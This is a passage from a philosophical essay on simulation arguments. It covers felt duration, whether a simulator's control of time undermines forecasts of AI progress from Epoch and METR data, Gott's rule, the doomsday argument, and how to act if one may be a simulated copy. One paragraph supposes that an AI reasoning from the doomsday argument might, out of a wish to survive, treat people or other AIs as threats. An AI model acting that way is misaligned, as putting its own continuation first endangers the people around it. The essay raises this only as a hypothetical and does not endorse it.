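| Share of the host universe, from Finney | 1 to 100 | 1 to 100 |
| Size of mind and time, from Pereira | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

A simulator could still manipulate felt time to some extent by changing the speed of only some parts of the simulation. If it ran minds at ten times their normal speed for one simulated year, people would experience ten years in that time, but they would see the world in slow motion.

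### Mogensen's case against felt duration

Mogensen gives the most careful criticism of felt duration as a measure, but his subject is welfare. He asks whether a pain is worse for someone because it feels longer. Applying his answer to credences is a further step.

If felt duration depends on how fast our thoughts move relative to outside events, Mogensen sees no reason why a longer felt duration should make a pain of a given intensity worse. He also considers the theory that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that time feels slower when there are more frames per second. Extra frames could make a pain worse if we are briefly unconscious between frames, because they might fill some of the gaps and so make the pain take up more clock time. But if each frame lasts $x$ milliseconds and each gap $y$, filling every gap makes the pain worse by a factor of only $1 + y/x$. With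 frames and gaps of equal length, even a mind that runs a million times faster than ours would suffer at most twice as much per minute.

*The Subject in Subjective Time* replies that this dismisses the speed of thought too quickly. The relevant change also speeds up the thoughts involved in perception, so that the world seems to move in slow motion. Speed seems irrelevant to how bad a pain is because we imagine only our minds racing. The author would not exchange a second of agony for half a second that felt like a million years, but admits that this conviction is hard to derive from a principle.

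Mogensen also imagines simulations that run at different speeds. Tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, and after her death people use the recordings to simulate her life many times. Some runs take less than an hour and others take decades. Many people feel that each copy's experiences must be equally good or bad for her, because no copy can tell how fast her simulation runs.

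Mogensen replies that to call two lives indistinguishable, we must first decide which moments of one correspond to which moments of the other. Matching them by clock time makes the lives look very different, and matching them by felt time assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. It also isn't enough that *some* matching makes every pair of moments indistinguishable. Suppose a mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain for one second, and another such mind feels the same pain for two. We can match each moment $t$ of the shorter pain with the moment $2t$ of the longer one so that no pair differs, even though two seconds of pain are surely worse than one.

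Another argument for equal welfare is that all the copies perform the same computation, and the standard mathematical model of computation doesn't include elapsed time. Mogensen answers that this omission is a known weakness of the model as a description of minds, because thinking and experience take time.

Someone could accept all this and still hold that a copy of Simone should give equal credence to being in a fast run and a slow one. The slow copy's pain might matter more even if she is no more likely to be the slow copy. Adlam's view ties credence to caring, which makes this distinction harder to maintain. Under it, if you cared about two copies in proportion to the host time their lives take, and one ran 100 times slower, you should bet as if you were 99% confident of being the slow one.

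Suppose you know that one mind feels a constant pain for one second and another feels it for two, and you could be either. The longer pain contains twice as many observer-moments, so you should be two-thirds confident that yours is the two-second pain. A digital computer at a fixed clock speed would also take twice as many steps to simulate the longer pain. Counting the steps of the simulated mind gives 2 to 1 for the two pains and 1 to 1 for a fast and a slow copy of Simone, which seems right in both cases. Counting steps may even be compatible with Mogensen's view, since a 2023 version of *Welfare and Felt Duration* gives some credence to the idea that neither objective nor subjective duration ultimately explains why longer pains are worse.

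Counting steps doesn't work if experience is continuous, as it may be in biological brains. Mogensen raises this objection to counting frames, since a continuous mind has no definite number of them. The same problem would affect comparisons between simulated people and people in the base world, whose brains may not work in steps. One could instead compare stretches of life with the same content, so that an hour's wait for a bus counts equally for a person in the base world and for a simulated copy who waits an hour by her own watch.

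## Whether altered time undermines conclusions from the pace of AI progress

AI systems have improved quickly since about 2012, and people draw at least three kinds of conclusion from the pace. Forecasters extend the trend to estimate how capable AI will be in a year or two. Some writers infer that a simulator is speeding up events. Others use the pace to estimate where in history we live and how close we might be to its end. A sceptic could object to all of them that a simulator may have altered time, so nobody in the simulation knows how fast anything really happens.

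This objection covers several different things a simulator could do. It could change the speed of the whole simulation, slow down only the minds in it, invent part of the past, or stop everything early. Only some of these would make a forecast less reliable.

### Undercutting defeaters

Suppose the pencil marks on a door frame indicate that a girl has grown six centimetres in a year. If a nurse measures her and finds she is no taller than a year ago, the measurement is a rebutting defeater, meaning evidence that the conclusion is false. If her brother instead admits that he repainted the frame and redrew the marks, his admission is an undercutting defeater. She may well have grown six centimetres, but the marks are now a poor reason to think so.

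How poor depends on what the brother was likely to draw. Suppose honest marks would look like this 80% of the time if she had grown and 4% of the time if she hadn't, so they favour growth by 20 to 1. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that her brother made them up. If he would draw marks like these 80% of the time whatever her height, the likelihood ratio falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 1.9$$

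But if he would draw marks like these only 4% of the time, the ratio is still 10.5. A suspicion of fakery weakens evidence most when a faker would probably have produced that particular evidence.

Altered time weakens a conclusion about AI only to the extent that it would give us the same records even if the conclusion were false.

### Forecasts from a trend

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before answering. In September 2026, Epoch published a straight-line fit to the 13 reasoning models released since September 2024 that had set a new record on release. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models of the older, non-reasoning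 kind.

The last of the 13 is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. It scored 162.5, very close to the line. The line reaches 168 when extended to 12 November 2026, and the 90% range for the next record is 164.5 to 174.1.

A model's score doesn't depend on any clock. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability, in which the probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

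$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Time matters only when somebody plots the abilities against release dates.

Suppose a simulator ran 2025 at the speed of the host world and 2026 a hundred times slower. Progress per host year would fall from 14 points to 0.14. But as the previous section explained, every score and release date inside the simulation would stay the same. The forecast is about dates inside the simulation, so it is just as good as it would be in the base world.

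Slowing only human minds doesn't change the figure either. If they had run at a tenth of their normal speed since before 2024, a year would have felt like five weeks, and progress would have felt like 140 points a year. The graph would still rise by 14 points per calendar year. People might feel that AI was advancing very fast, but kettles would also seem to boil faster and traffic to move faster, by the same factor, so slowed minds couldn't explain why AI in particular seemed fast.

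Another measure in Epoch's report, METR's "time horizon", does depend on human speed. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. If people had always thought ten times more slowly, the tasks would take them about ten times as long by the clock, and every model's horizon would be about ten times longer. But the horizon would grow at the same rate, doubling from ten hours to twenty in the months it now takes to double from one hour to two.

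Slowing minds partway through is different, because slower researchers get less done in a year. Forecasters would see progress slow and adjust for it. A simulator who slows everybody down next year could make today's forecast fail, but so could a war or a chip shortage.

#### A false past

A false past is more serious. If the simulation started on 1 January 2026, with invented records of everything earlier, nine of Epoch's 13 models would predate it. The other four models' scores rise from 156.2 in February to 162.5 in June, and a line fitted to them rises by about 19 points a year. Each score has a margin of error of roughly three points either way, so we can't tell from four models released in four months whether the true rate is 19 points a year or 14.

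If a simulator gave people a false past, the release dates of AI models would be less reliable than their test scores. As long as the old models still exist, people can test them again and confirm that GPT-4 is much weaker than GPT-5, but no such test can confirm that GPT-4 came out in March 2023. They could therefore measure how much better the newer models are, but they would have to trust the recorded dates to calculate the pace.

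Even if the simulator invented the past, the records of it may be accurate. If it copied them from a world in which those years happened, the trend would still be good evidence of how such progress tends to go. The forecast fails only if the records are wrong. As in the door frame example, one can ask how likely a careless or deceitful simulator would be to invent this steady trend rather than some other history.

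#### An early stop

If a simulator stops the world early, the whole graph stays intact, but the date that the forecast is about may never arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the record will pass 180 by the end of 2027 if the world is still running, and a 10% chance that a simulator will have stopped the world by then. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

The two chances may not be independent. *Our Reality* predicts that the simulation will end or reset once humans either lose control to a superintelligent AI or do something that ensures they will never build one. If so, faster progress brings the end closer. The end would not affect forecasts of AI below the critical level, but it would leave little or no time for forecasts of AI far above it to come true.

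### Whether the doubt stops at AI

The possibility of a false past is a reason to dismiss forecasts about AI while trusting everything else only if there is reason to think that the simulator faked the history of AI in particular. If the world began in 2026, everyone's memories of earlier years are implanted, including those of school, elections and the price of bread.

Some knowledge would survive because people can check it again. A physicist can repeat a measurement of gravity today, and an engineer can retest an old model. But people couldn't recover knowledge that depends on when things happened, such as how fast the climate has warmed, how quickly economies grow, or how long a medicine's side effects take to appear. The doubt therefore extends well beyond AI, though at first it doesn't extend to everything.

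A simulator that can alter time might also change the simulation's other rules tomorrow. Repeating an experiment a hundred times today shows how the simulation has behaved today. To expect the same result next week, we have to assume that the simulator won't change the program, and no observation could guarantee that. But people in the base world can't guarantee that nature will stay regular either. This is the problem of induction, and adding a simulator makes it more vivid without giving any special reason to doubt forecasts about computers.

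The possibility that the simulation will stop early is even harder to apply only to AI forecasts, because it affects every prediction about later dates. If the world ended in 2030, the AI forecasts would fail, but so would astronomers' prediction of a total solar eclipse in August 2045. Someone who declines to prepare for powerful AI because the simulation may stop first has the same reason not to save for retirement.

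The doubt also tends to weaken its own support. The main reason to suspect a simulator with a special interest in AI is that AI seems about to become very powerful, and part of the evidence for that is the trend. If the simulator invented the trend, we have less reason to think that AI is about to become powerful here. It would be selective scepticism of the kind Birch describes to distrust the trend when forecasting but rely on it when guessing what simulators want. (This doesn't quite make the position incoherent, since a simulator might invent such a trend because AI mattered in its own world.)

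### From fast progress to a simulator

*Our Reality* also concludes that recent progress in computing, AI and biotechnology "looks artificially accelerated", and that this lets the simulator reach the critical period quickly and with less computation.

Running the simulation faster would not make progress look faster to the people inside, and it would not save computation. A simulator could save computation by making discoveries come earlier in simulated history, for example by arranging lucky breakthroughs, because it would then have fewer years of everyone else's lives to simulate. But the simulator in the post wants to know what sort of AI an unsimulated species would build, and rushing a species could spoil the results because it may then build a different AI. Starting the simulation in 2012 from a saved history would save more computation without changing the pace of progress.

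Even if some simulators do speed up progress, the pace is evidence for simulation only if it is more likely in a simulation than in the base world. Its probability in a simulation can't exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by its probability in the base world. If progress this fast had a 30% chance of occurring in the base world, the ratio is at most 3.3, and someone who began with a 1% credence in being simulated can raise it to at most about 3%. To get from 1% to an even chance, the pace would need to have had no more than about a 1% chance of occurring in the base world.

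The recent pace of AI progress doesn't look that strange, because it has ordinary explanations. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four measures it studied, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Around the same time, developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and let models do more computation before answering. The three measures mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and reward the correct ones. Progress hasn't sped up on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because developers hadn't trained their models much for such conditions, though there was also too little early data to detect a small change.

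#### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

AI progress at Anthropic has since accelerated further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. The blogger thezvi quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the cause, and thinks most of the present acceleration comes from using AI to do the research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR roughly estimates AI's share at 80%.

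The size of the acceleration is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

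Employees believe the effect on their own work is much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gives these answers little weight, partly because staff finishing their own tasks 12 times faster doesn't mean the company develops models 12 times faster.

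According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a similar explanation in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in Google DeepMind's growing capabilities.

Neither account needs a simulator, because AI that helps with research would speed up progress in the base world too. If a simulator had sped up all AI progress, we would expect progress on WeirdML to have sped up with the rest. If the causes were training methods and how easily a computer can check the answers, we would expect differences between kinds of task. A simulator could have arranged those differences too, but then we would need a reason why it did.

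#### Surprise and double counting

People who find the pace of AI progress uncanny may be reacting to errors in their own forecasts. thezvi finds it odd that METR's figure surprised so many people, and mentions that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. When an event surprises only some forecasters, the simplest explanation is that some of them had a poor model of AI research.

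We might also count the same evidence twice here. Living near the creation of advanced AI may be evidence of being simulated, for reasons discussed earlier. But people in the base world who live just before advanced AI will probably also see rapid progress, since that progress is what brought them close to it. Once we have accounted for how close we are to advanced AI, the pace is further evidence of being simulated only if simulated worlds progress faster than unsimulated ones at the same stage, and nobody has observed a second history to compare with ours.

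### Gott's rule

The pace of progress also affects estimates of where we are in history, although the best-known method ignores it. That method, which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993, assumes that we are observing something at a random point in its lifetime.

Let $z$ be how long the thing has lasted so far. If every point in its lifetime is equally likely to be the present, there is a 95% chance that between 2.5% and 97.5% of the lifetime is over. Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, gives a general formula, which for 95% confidence becomes

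$$\frac{z}{0.975} \le z_{\text{total}} \le \frac{z}{0.025}$$

The time remaining is therefore between $z/39$ and $39z$. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, became the leading approach to AI after such a network won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Fourteen years have passed since then, so Gott's rule gives a 95% chance that deep learning will last between about four months and 546 years more.

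These limits would be the same if progress had stalled in 2015. They also depend on what we decide to time. AI research began as a field in 1956, so it has lasted 70 years, and the same rule gives it between 1.8 and 2,730 more. The two answers don't conflict, since people could go on doing AI research after abandoning deep learning. But neither gives a date for superintelligent AI or for any disaster.

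Lacki uses a parody to show that the limits are less informative than they look. In it, a teacher reasons that, since Copernicus taught us not to assume we are at the centre of things, we are probably not in the middle of history. Applied to deep learning, this "Noonday Argument" gives 95% confidence that the time remaining is *not* between about 12.7 and 15.5 years. The argument is as valid as Gott's rule if our position is random, yet it is compatible with deep learning ending tomorrow or lasting forever. Gott's rule leaves out the two ends of history instead of the middle, which is a choice about how to draw the interval.

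### The doomsday argument

The Bayesian version of the doomsday argument doesn't rely on that decision. It uses the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and your birth rank, meaning how many people were born before you. Under SSA, if $N$ people will ever live, the chance of having any particular rank is $1/N$, as long as $N$ is large enough for that rank to exist.

About 109 billion people have been born so far. If the eventual total is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion, your birth rank is 1,000 times more likely under the smaller total, so you would be 99.9% confident that humanity will end relatively soon.

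Brewer and colleagues reach the same factor of $1/N$ with full indexical conditioning. Somebody exactly like Alice, including her birth rank, is equally likely to exist under either total, and the chance of selecting her is one in $N$. They note that this factor is modest compared with strong evidence from elsewhere. If you had independent reasons to think the larger total was a million times more likely, you should still favour it by 1,000 to 1 after considering your rank.

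The self-indication assumption (SIA) cancels the factor, because it gives the larger total 1,000 times the weight from the start. Lacki rejects both assumptions. Under SIA, a person would have to start out believing that a galaxy-wide future is at least 10²⁰ times more likely than extinction in 2100. Under SSA with no restriction on who counts as an observer, the hypothesis that you are the only conscious being gains a factor of 109 billion over the hypothesis that everyone ever born was conscious. Lacki treats this support for solipsism as a reason to give up the argument. A defender could reply that solipsism was very improbable to begin with, but its initial probability would have to be below one in 109 billion for it to stay unlikely.

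### Which clock history runs on

Freddie deBoer argues from what he calls the temporal Copernican principle that we shouldn't expect the most important period in history to fall within our lifetimes. A long life lasts a hundred years, while humanity may last 300,000, so an overlap seems very unlikely. Scott Alexander replies in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that the likelihood depends on what determines how events are distributed through history.

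Asteroid strikes are spread evenly over calendar time, so the chance that the largest one hits during a given century is about 0.03%. The number of great playwrights in a period depends on how many people live then, and about 7% of all humans who have ever lived are alive now. Inventions follow technological and economic advance, and Alexander estimates that about 20% of all economic growth, measured on a logarithmic scale so that each doubling counts equally, has happened since deBoer was born. A similar calculation with productivity gives 15%.

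Alexander uses the 15% to estimate the chance of another transformation as large as agriculture or industry. History contains two of these, so a lifetime that covers 15% of all advance should contain about 0.3 of one, and he puts the chance at roughly 30%. This assumes that such changes keep arriving at the same rate per unit of advance, and two examples are weak evidence for that. Alexander doesn't rely on this estimate himself. He says the prior probability of being born in Los Angeles is 0.05%, but anyone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number.

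The pace of AI progress does matter on Alexander's third clock. If a company makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, that year covers more of the total advance, and something momentous is more likely to happen in it. But one can't simply apply Gott's rule to points on Epoch's index, because the rule depends on what fraction of the total is over, and the index has no natural zero.

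#### Counting observers who keep doubling

Gott's rule can instead count observer-moments. Suppose the people and AI systems that could ask how long deep learning will last have so far had $M$ observer-moments between them. There is then a 97.5% chance that the eventual total will be less than $40M$. If the total doubles every $d$ years, it reaches $40M$ after

$$d \times \log_2 40 \approx 5.3\,d \text{ years}$$

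The doubling times in the table are only illustrations.

| What is counted since 2012 | 2.5% chance that less remains than | Even chance that less remains than | 2.5% chance that more remains than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 0.36 years | 14 years | 546 years |
| Observer-moments that double every two years | 27 days | 2 years | 10.6 years |
| Observer-moments that double every year | 13 days | 1 year | 5.3 years |
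| Observer-moments that double every six months | 7 days | 6 months | 2.7 years |

Counting observers instead of years lowers the upper limit from centuries to a few years, and Lacki explains why calendar time is misleading here. In an exponentially growing population, most of the people who measure the age of something live near its end. Suppose deep learning lasts 40 years and the number of observer-moments doubles every year. Half of them fall in the final year, which is the last 2.5% of the period. Everyone who applies Gott's rule to calendar time in that year will be wrong, so the rule fails 50% of the time instead of the expected 5%.

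The short limits assume that the doubling continues until the end. If it stopped today and observers kept asking at the current rate, the upper limit for past yearly doubling would rise from 5.3 years to about 56. Slower growth would therefore delay the predicted end, which seems backwards to anyone who expects a booming field to outlast a stagnant one.

It is also unclear whose observer-moments to count. An AI that accepted the doomsday argument and counted only AIs, with their observer-moments doubling every six months, would see an even chance that AIs will end within six months. A person who counted only human births would get a figure of more than 800 years, the time it takes to add another 109 billion people at about 130 million births a year. The two could live in the same world, share all their information and still disagree, like Neal's human and simulated pen pals. If the AI wanted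 to survive, it might act on its prediction and treat people or other AIs as threats, though its only evidence of danger would be its own place in a sequence. Under SIA, that place would give it no reason to expect an early end.

### What altered time does to our place in history

A uniform clock change has no effect on Gott's rule in calendar years, or on birth ranks. It matters only to someone who weights observer-moments by host time. Simulating a world full of AI systems might take more and more computation. Suppose each simulated year takes the simulator's computer twice as long as the year before. Measured by host time, each year then has twice the weight of the previous one, even if the number of observers never changes, and the upper limit falls from 546 years to 5.3. The inhabitants could never detect the slowdown. If felt time is the better measure, as the comparison of fast and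 slow runs suggested, the limits do not change.

Changing the speed of some minds alters the count by felt time, but this doesn't require a simulator, because programs in the base world can run faster than human thought. Those programs affect the count only if they are conscious, or at least belong in the reference class.

A false past shortens the history that people have lived through. If the simulation began in 2020, deep learning has lasted six years instead of 14, and Gott's rule, applied to calendar years, predicts that it will last between 0.15 and 234 more years. But if observer-moments have doubled every year, the last six years contain more than 98% of them, so removing the first eight years hardly changes the prediction, and the upper limit stays at about 5.3 years. A false past would undermine the forecast from Epoch's trend much more, because that forecast depends on the early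 records being true.

An early stop doesn't undermine a conclusion about how much time is left, since it is one way time could run out. A simulator that stops and starts again is a greater danger. Suppose it runs a history once and then reruns the final 1% another 999 times, with the same number of people alive throughout. About 91% of all observers live in that final 1%. Gott's rule assumes that we are equally likely to be anywhere in history, which is badly wrong here even though every calendar in every run is correct.

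## How to act when one may be a simulated copy

Suppose people in the base world rerun one decade of their own past 999 times, change nothing, and stop each rerun when the decade ends. A woman who lived through that decade then exists 1,000 times, once as the original and 999 times as a copy. None of the thousand can tell which she is, but each has to decide what to do with her savings.

She can feed hungry people in her town, which does 1 unit of good whether she is the original or a copy. Or she can pay for research that will help people born centuries later, which does X units of good if she is the original and none if she is a copy, because the copies' worlds stop too soon.

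### Choosing by credence and choosing a policy

She could start from the probability that she is the original. By the indifference principle, her credence in this should be 1/1,000, so the expected value is X/1,000 for the research and 1 for the food.

Or she could choose a policy for all thousand. The copies have her memories and reason as she does, so they decide whatever she decides. Buying food would then do 1,000 units of good in total, while funding research would do X, because only the original's donation has any effect.

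By either method, the research is the better choice when X exceeds 1,000. It is easy to combine the two methods by mistake, which counts the copies twice. If she divides X by 1,000 because she is probably a copy, and also multiplies the food by 1,000 because her copies will act as she does, X would have to exceed a million.

The methods can disagree if she doesn't know how many copies there are. Suppose there are no reruns if a fair coin lands heads and 999 if it lands tails. A policy of buying food does 1 unit of good on heads and 1,000 on tails, an average of 500.5. A policy of funding research does X units in both cases, because the original exists either way.

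If she goes by credence instead, she needs a rule for cases where the number of observers is uncertain. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with only her exact duplicates in the reference class, she thinks heads and tails are equally likely and is just over 50% confident that she is the original. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), her credence in being the original is only 2/1,001.

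She also has to decide which effects to count. Under causal decision theory, she counts only what her own act causes. Under evidential decision theory, she also counts what her act is evidence for, including that her copies are acting the same way.

| Method | The research is better if X exceeds |
|---|---|
| Policy chosen before the coin toss | 500.5 |
| SSA, counting only her own act | about 2 |
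| SIA, counting only her own act | 500.5 |
| SSA, counting her copies' acts too | 500.5 |
| SIA, counting her copies' acts too | about 999 |

The second row looks like a mistake if she cares about all the good that she and her copies do. If X is 100, she would fund the research and do 100 units of good, whereas buying food would do 500.5 on average. The last row is too cautious because SIA already gives extra weight to the world with many copies.

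Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011) avoids the problem by looking for the right decision without assigning probabilities to being one copy or another. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) keeps such probabilities and examines which ones would lead a causal decision theorist to the policy that looked best in advance. In the coin example, the probabilities given by SIA do so.

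The calculation also changes when copies share a world. If all thousand women lived in the same town and any one of them could feed everybody there, the food would be worth 1 in total, not 1,000. In a comment on *Our Reality*, Vladimir Nesov argues that several instances of a mind in one world jointly shape that world, so we shouldn't count it once for each instance.

### Tomasik's calculation

Many people who want to do as much good as possible think the far future matters overwhelmingly because it could contain many more minds than the present. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, argues that this view overlooks our possible copies. If most of them live in short simulations, they can help the beings around them but can't affect a distant future. His example of short-term help is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer, and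 his example of long-term help is persuading people that it is wrong to run detailed ecosystem simulations.

He measures quantities of experience in years of a typical human life. Let $E$ be all the experience on Earth over the next century or two, and $N$ the experience that an average civilisation's computers will eventually contain. The calculation also needs three other quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Tomasik's estimate |
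|---|---|---|
| $T$ | How much more it matters to influence a year of future experience, which may be more intense and easier to control | 10⁴ |
| $D$ | The discount for how hard it is to influence the far future | 10⁻³ |
| $F$ | The share of future experience that belongs to simulations of planets about to colonise space | 10⁻⁶ |

Simulations of such planets contain $NF$ years of experience for every $E$ years on a real one. The chance of being on a real planet is therefore $E/(E+NF)$. Long-term work is worth $N \times T \times D$ there and nothing in a short simulation, while short-term work is worth $E$ in both. The ratio of long-term to short-term value is

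$$\frac{L}{S} = \frac{E}{E+NF} \times \frac{N\,T\,D}{E} = \frac{T\,D}{E/N + F}$$

Tomasik suggests that $E/N$ may be below 10⁻³⁰, which is negligible next to $F$, so the ratio is about $TD/F$, or ten million. If nobody ran such simulations, $F$ would be zero and the ratio would be at least 10³¹. A larger future no longer makes long-term work look better, because it also contains more simulations. Adding up the effects of all one's copies, without asking which copy one is, gives the same ratio.

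Tomasik stresses that the inputs are guesses. He gets $D$ by supposing that we are about a tenth as good at telling whether a long-term action helps or harms as we are for a short-term one, and that later generations will probably override our efforts. For $T$, he supposes that 0.01% of future experience is a hundred million times as intense as ours. He thinks $F$ could be close to 1 or below 10⁻¹⁵.

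With his values for $T$ and $D$, long-term work does more good whatever $F$ is, because $TD$ is 10 and $F$ can't exceed 1. But if future experience is no more intense or controllable than ours, $T$ is 1, and short-term work does more good once more than a thousandth of future experience belongs to such simulations. So the comparison depends heavily on a guess about extreme emotions in distant computers. Tomasik concludes that long-term work probably still does more good, though by far less than people had assumed, and he favours a mixture of the two.

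#### Objections to the calculation

Tomasik says the argument does not require near certainty that we live in a simulation. If there is a 1% chance that $F$ is one in a million and a 99% chance that it is zero, each original still has an enormous number of copies on average, so counting all of them raises the ratio only from 10⁷ to about 10⁹.

But this reply depends on the method. Someone who uses SSA, starts with the same 1% and counts only their own acts will be about 99% confident that they are the original, so their ratio stays near 10³¹. Tomasik concedes that this kind of defence of long-term work might succeed for people who think of themselves as a single copy. The two methods agree when the number of simulations is known, but here they differ by a factor of 10²².

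Another objection is that simulations might last a long time. Tomasik expects most to be short, like most processes on present-day computers, because a simulator can run many short simulations with the computation that one long one takes. Even if a civilisation ran only long simulations, its computers would limit how much experience the simulations could contain, so the simulated far future should be smaller than the real one.

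Anyone who doubts that digital minds are conscious should put less weight on helping simulated people, since helping them does no good if they aren't conscious. They should also care less about the far future, which matters so much in this calculation because it may contain vast numbers of digital minds.

Tomasik is more worried that helping animals in a simulation might free up computation for more simulations. Suppose a simulated Earth contains 10,000 years of wild-animal experience for every human year, and its people reduce wildlife by 90%. If the simulators used all the saved computation to run more such Earths, they could run almost ten times as many, and total wild-animal experience would fall by only 0.09%. He replies that simulators may need only a certain number of Earths, and that much of the computation may go to things like weather, which wouldn't shrink with the wildlife. Both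 replies are reasonable, but they are guesses about why somebody is running the simulation.

### Acting as if unsimulated

One reason to ignore the possibility of simulation is that only the original can have large effects. Tomasik quotes Michael Vassar's remark that if you think you are Napoleon, you should act like Napoleon even if everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, because your actions matter a lot if you are right. A commenter on *Our Reality* similarly judges the relevance of simulations by their impact, and treats them as very detailed memories of events in the base world.

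The Napoleon comparison works best when acting on the mistaken belief does no harm. A patient who orders a cavalry charge does little harm, because there is no cavalry. But if the people in the copied women's worlds are conscious, each of the 999 copies who funds research leaves some of them hungry. Acting as if unsimulated is then right only if the original can do enough good to outweigh this harm, which in the first example means more than 1,000 units.

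The copies may also be able to have large effects. Wei Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* suggests that simulated people might be able to leave some simulations, for example by exploiting a flaw in the software or hardware, and reach universes with far more computing power than ours. Suppose each of the 999 copies had a one-in-a-million chance of doing a billion units of good this way. Together they could expect to do 999,000 units. But nobody has any idea what the real chance is, or whether an attempt would do more harm than good.

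Nesov focuses on the base world for a different reason. He argues that we may have no reason to care about most of our instances, even exact simulations of us, just as we needn't care about a large number somebody writes down that happens to encode our minds. For now, he takes the physical world to be what he should care about. If the woman agrees and gives no weight to anything that happens in a simulation, she should fund the research whenever X exceeds 1, however many copies there are.

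That view follows from her values, so counting copies can't refute it, but it is strange for somebody who cares about people wherever they live. One reply to Nesov is that a person who cares about suddenly ceasing to exist has reason to care whether a simulator will switch them off. Another is that an alien simulator may have invented our world, so that there is no original whose actions could matter more than ours.

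Robert Miles, who had posted an idea similar to the one in *Our Reality*, says in a comment there that he doesn't take it very seriously. He distrusts anthropic reasoning. He also thinks that a simulation is most useful if it has the same physics as the base world, and that we should therefore act in much the same way whether or not we live in one.

If the physics is the same, medicine and bridges will work the same way, which is enough for most everyday decisions. But a simulation with accurate physics can still stop next year. Miles's point also implies that the original and the copies will make the same choice, as the policy method assumes, but it doesn't determine which choice is best when some of their worlds are about to end.

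Bostrom recommends doing roughly what we would do if we weren't in a simulation, such as brushing our teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to people and animals. He allows for many weak or subtle exceptions, and thinks the possibility that we are in a simulation might matter more to how we create superintelligent AI.

### Hanson's advice

Hanson thinks the possibility that we are simulated should make some difference to how we live. He imagines that somebody in the future simulates a party at the turn of the millennium and joins it as a guest. The simulation may include only the people in the building, and if the guest goes for a walk, it may erase them and include the people in the street instead. A partygoer who knew this and wanted to live should keep the guest from leaving and make sure everyone has a good time, and would have no reason to save for retirement.

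Hanson argues that although we don't know that we are at such a party, the possibilities favour some choices on average. We should live more for today because many simulations may end early, and care less about our effects on distant people because they may be unconscious stand-ins. We should keep famous people happy and interested in us, since future people might be playing them. We should also be entertaining, try to take part in important events, and keep those events from ending. In case the simulators reward good behaviour, we should live in ways they would praise.

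This advice holds only "all else equal", and the reasons for it are often too weak to change a decision. If there is a 5% chance that a simulator will stop the world before you retire, a pension is worth about 5% less to you, but most people should still save for one. Some of the advice also conflicts: violence might entertain one simulator and disgust another, and a simulator who rewards kindness would presumably disapprove of people who care less about strangers. Bostrom thinks that Hanson's points may be sound but are quite weak, and that other considerations partly outweigh them.

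The advice to care less about others is especially doubtful. Tomasik points out that some simulators may simulate you and hardly anyone else, but many more probably simulate a wide range of people that includes you. It may also be hard to fake your friends without simulating them, and their friends too, so simulating everybody could be the easiest option. He therefore thinks the possibility that we are simulated gives us only a slight reason to favour the people we can see.

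### Whether looking for the simulator could end the world

People who discover that they are simulated may spoil the results of a simulation meant to show how unsimulated people behave. Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, argues that this makes some physics experiments dangerous. Physicists have proposed looking at high-energy cosmic rays for signs that space is a grid, as it might be in a crude simulation. Finding no grid would teach us little, because a better simulation would not show one, but finding one might lead the simulators to shut the world down.

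Greene compares running experiments to find out whether we live in a simulation to testing whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. If there is a 1% chance that an experiment would expose a simulation, and a 10% chance that the simulators would then end it, the risk of termination is 1 in 1,000. Greene thinks a collider experiment with even a 1 in 100,000 risk of destroying the world would need extreme rewards to justify it.

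He replies to the objection that this is a version of Pascal's Wager, the argument for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite. His argument uses only finite losses and ordinary probabilities, so its strength depends on how plausible those probabilities are.

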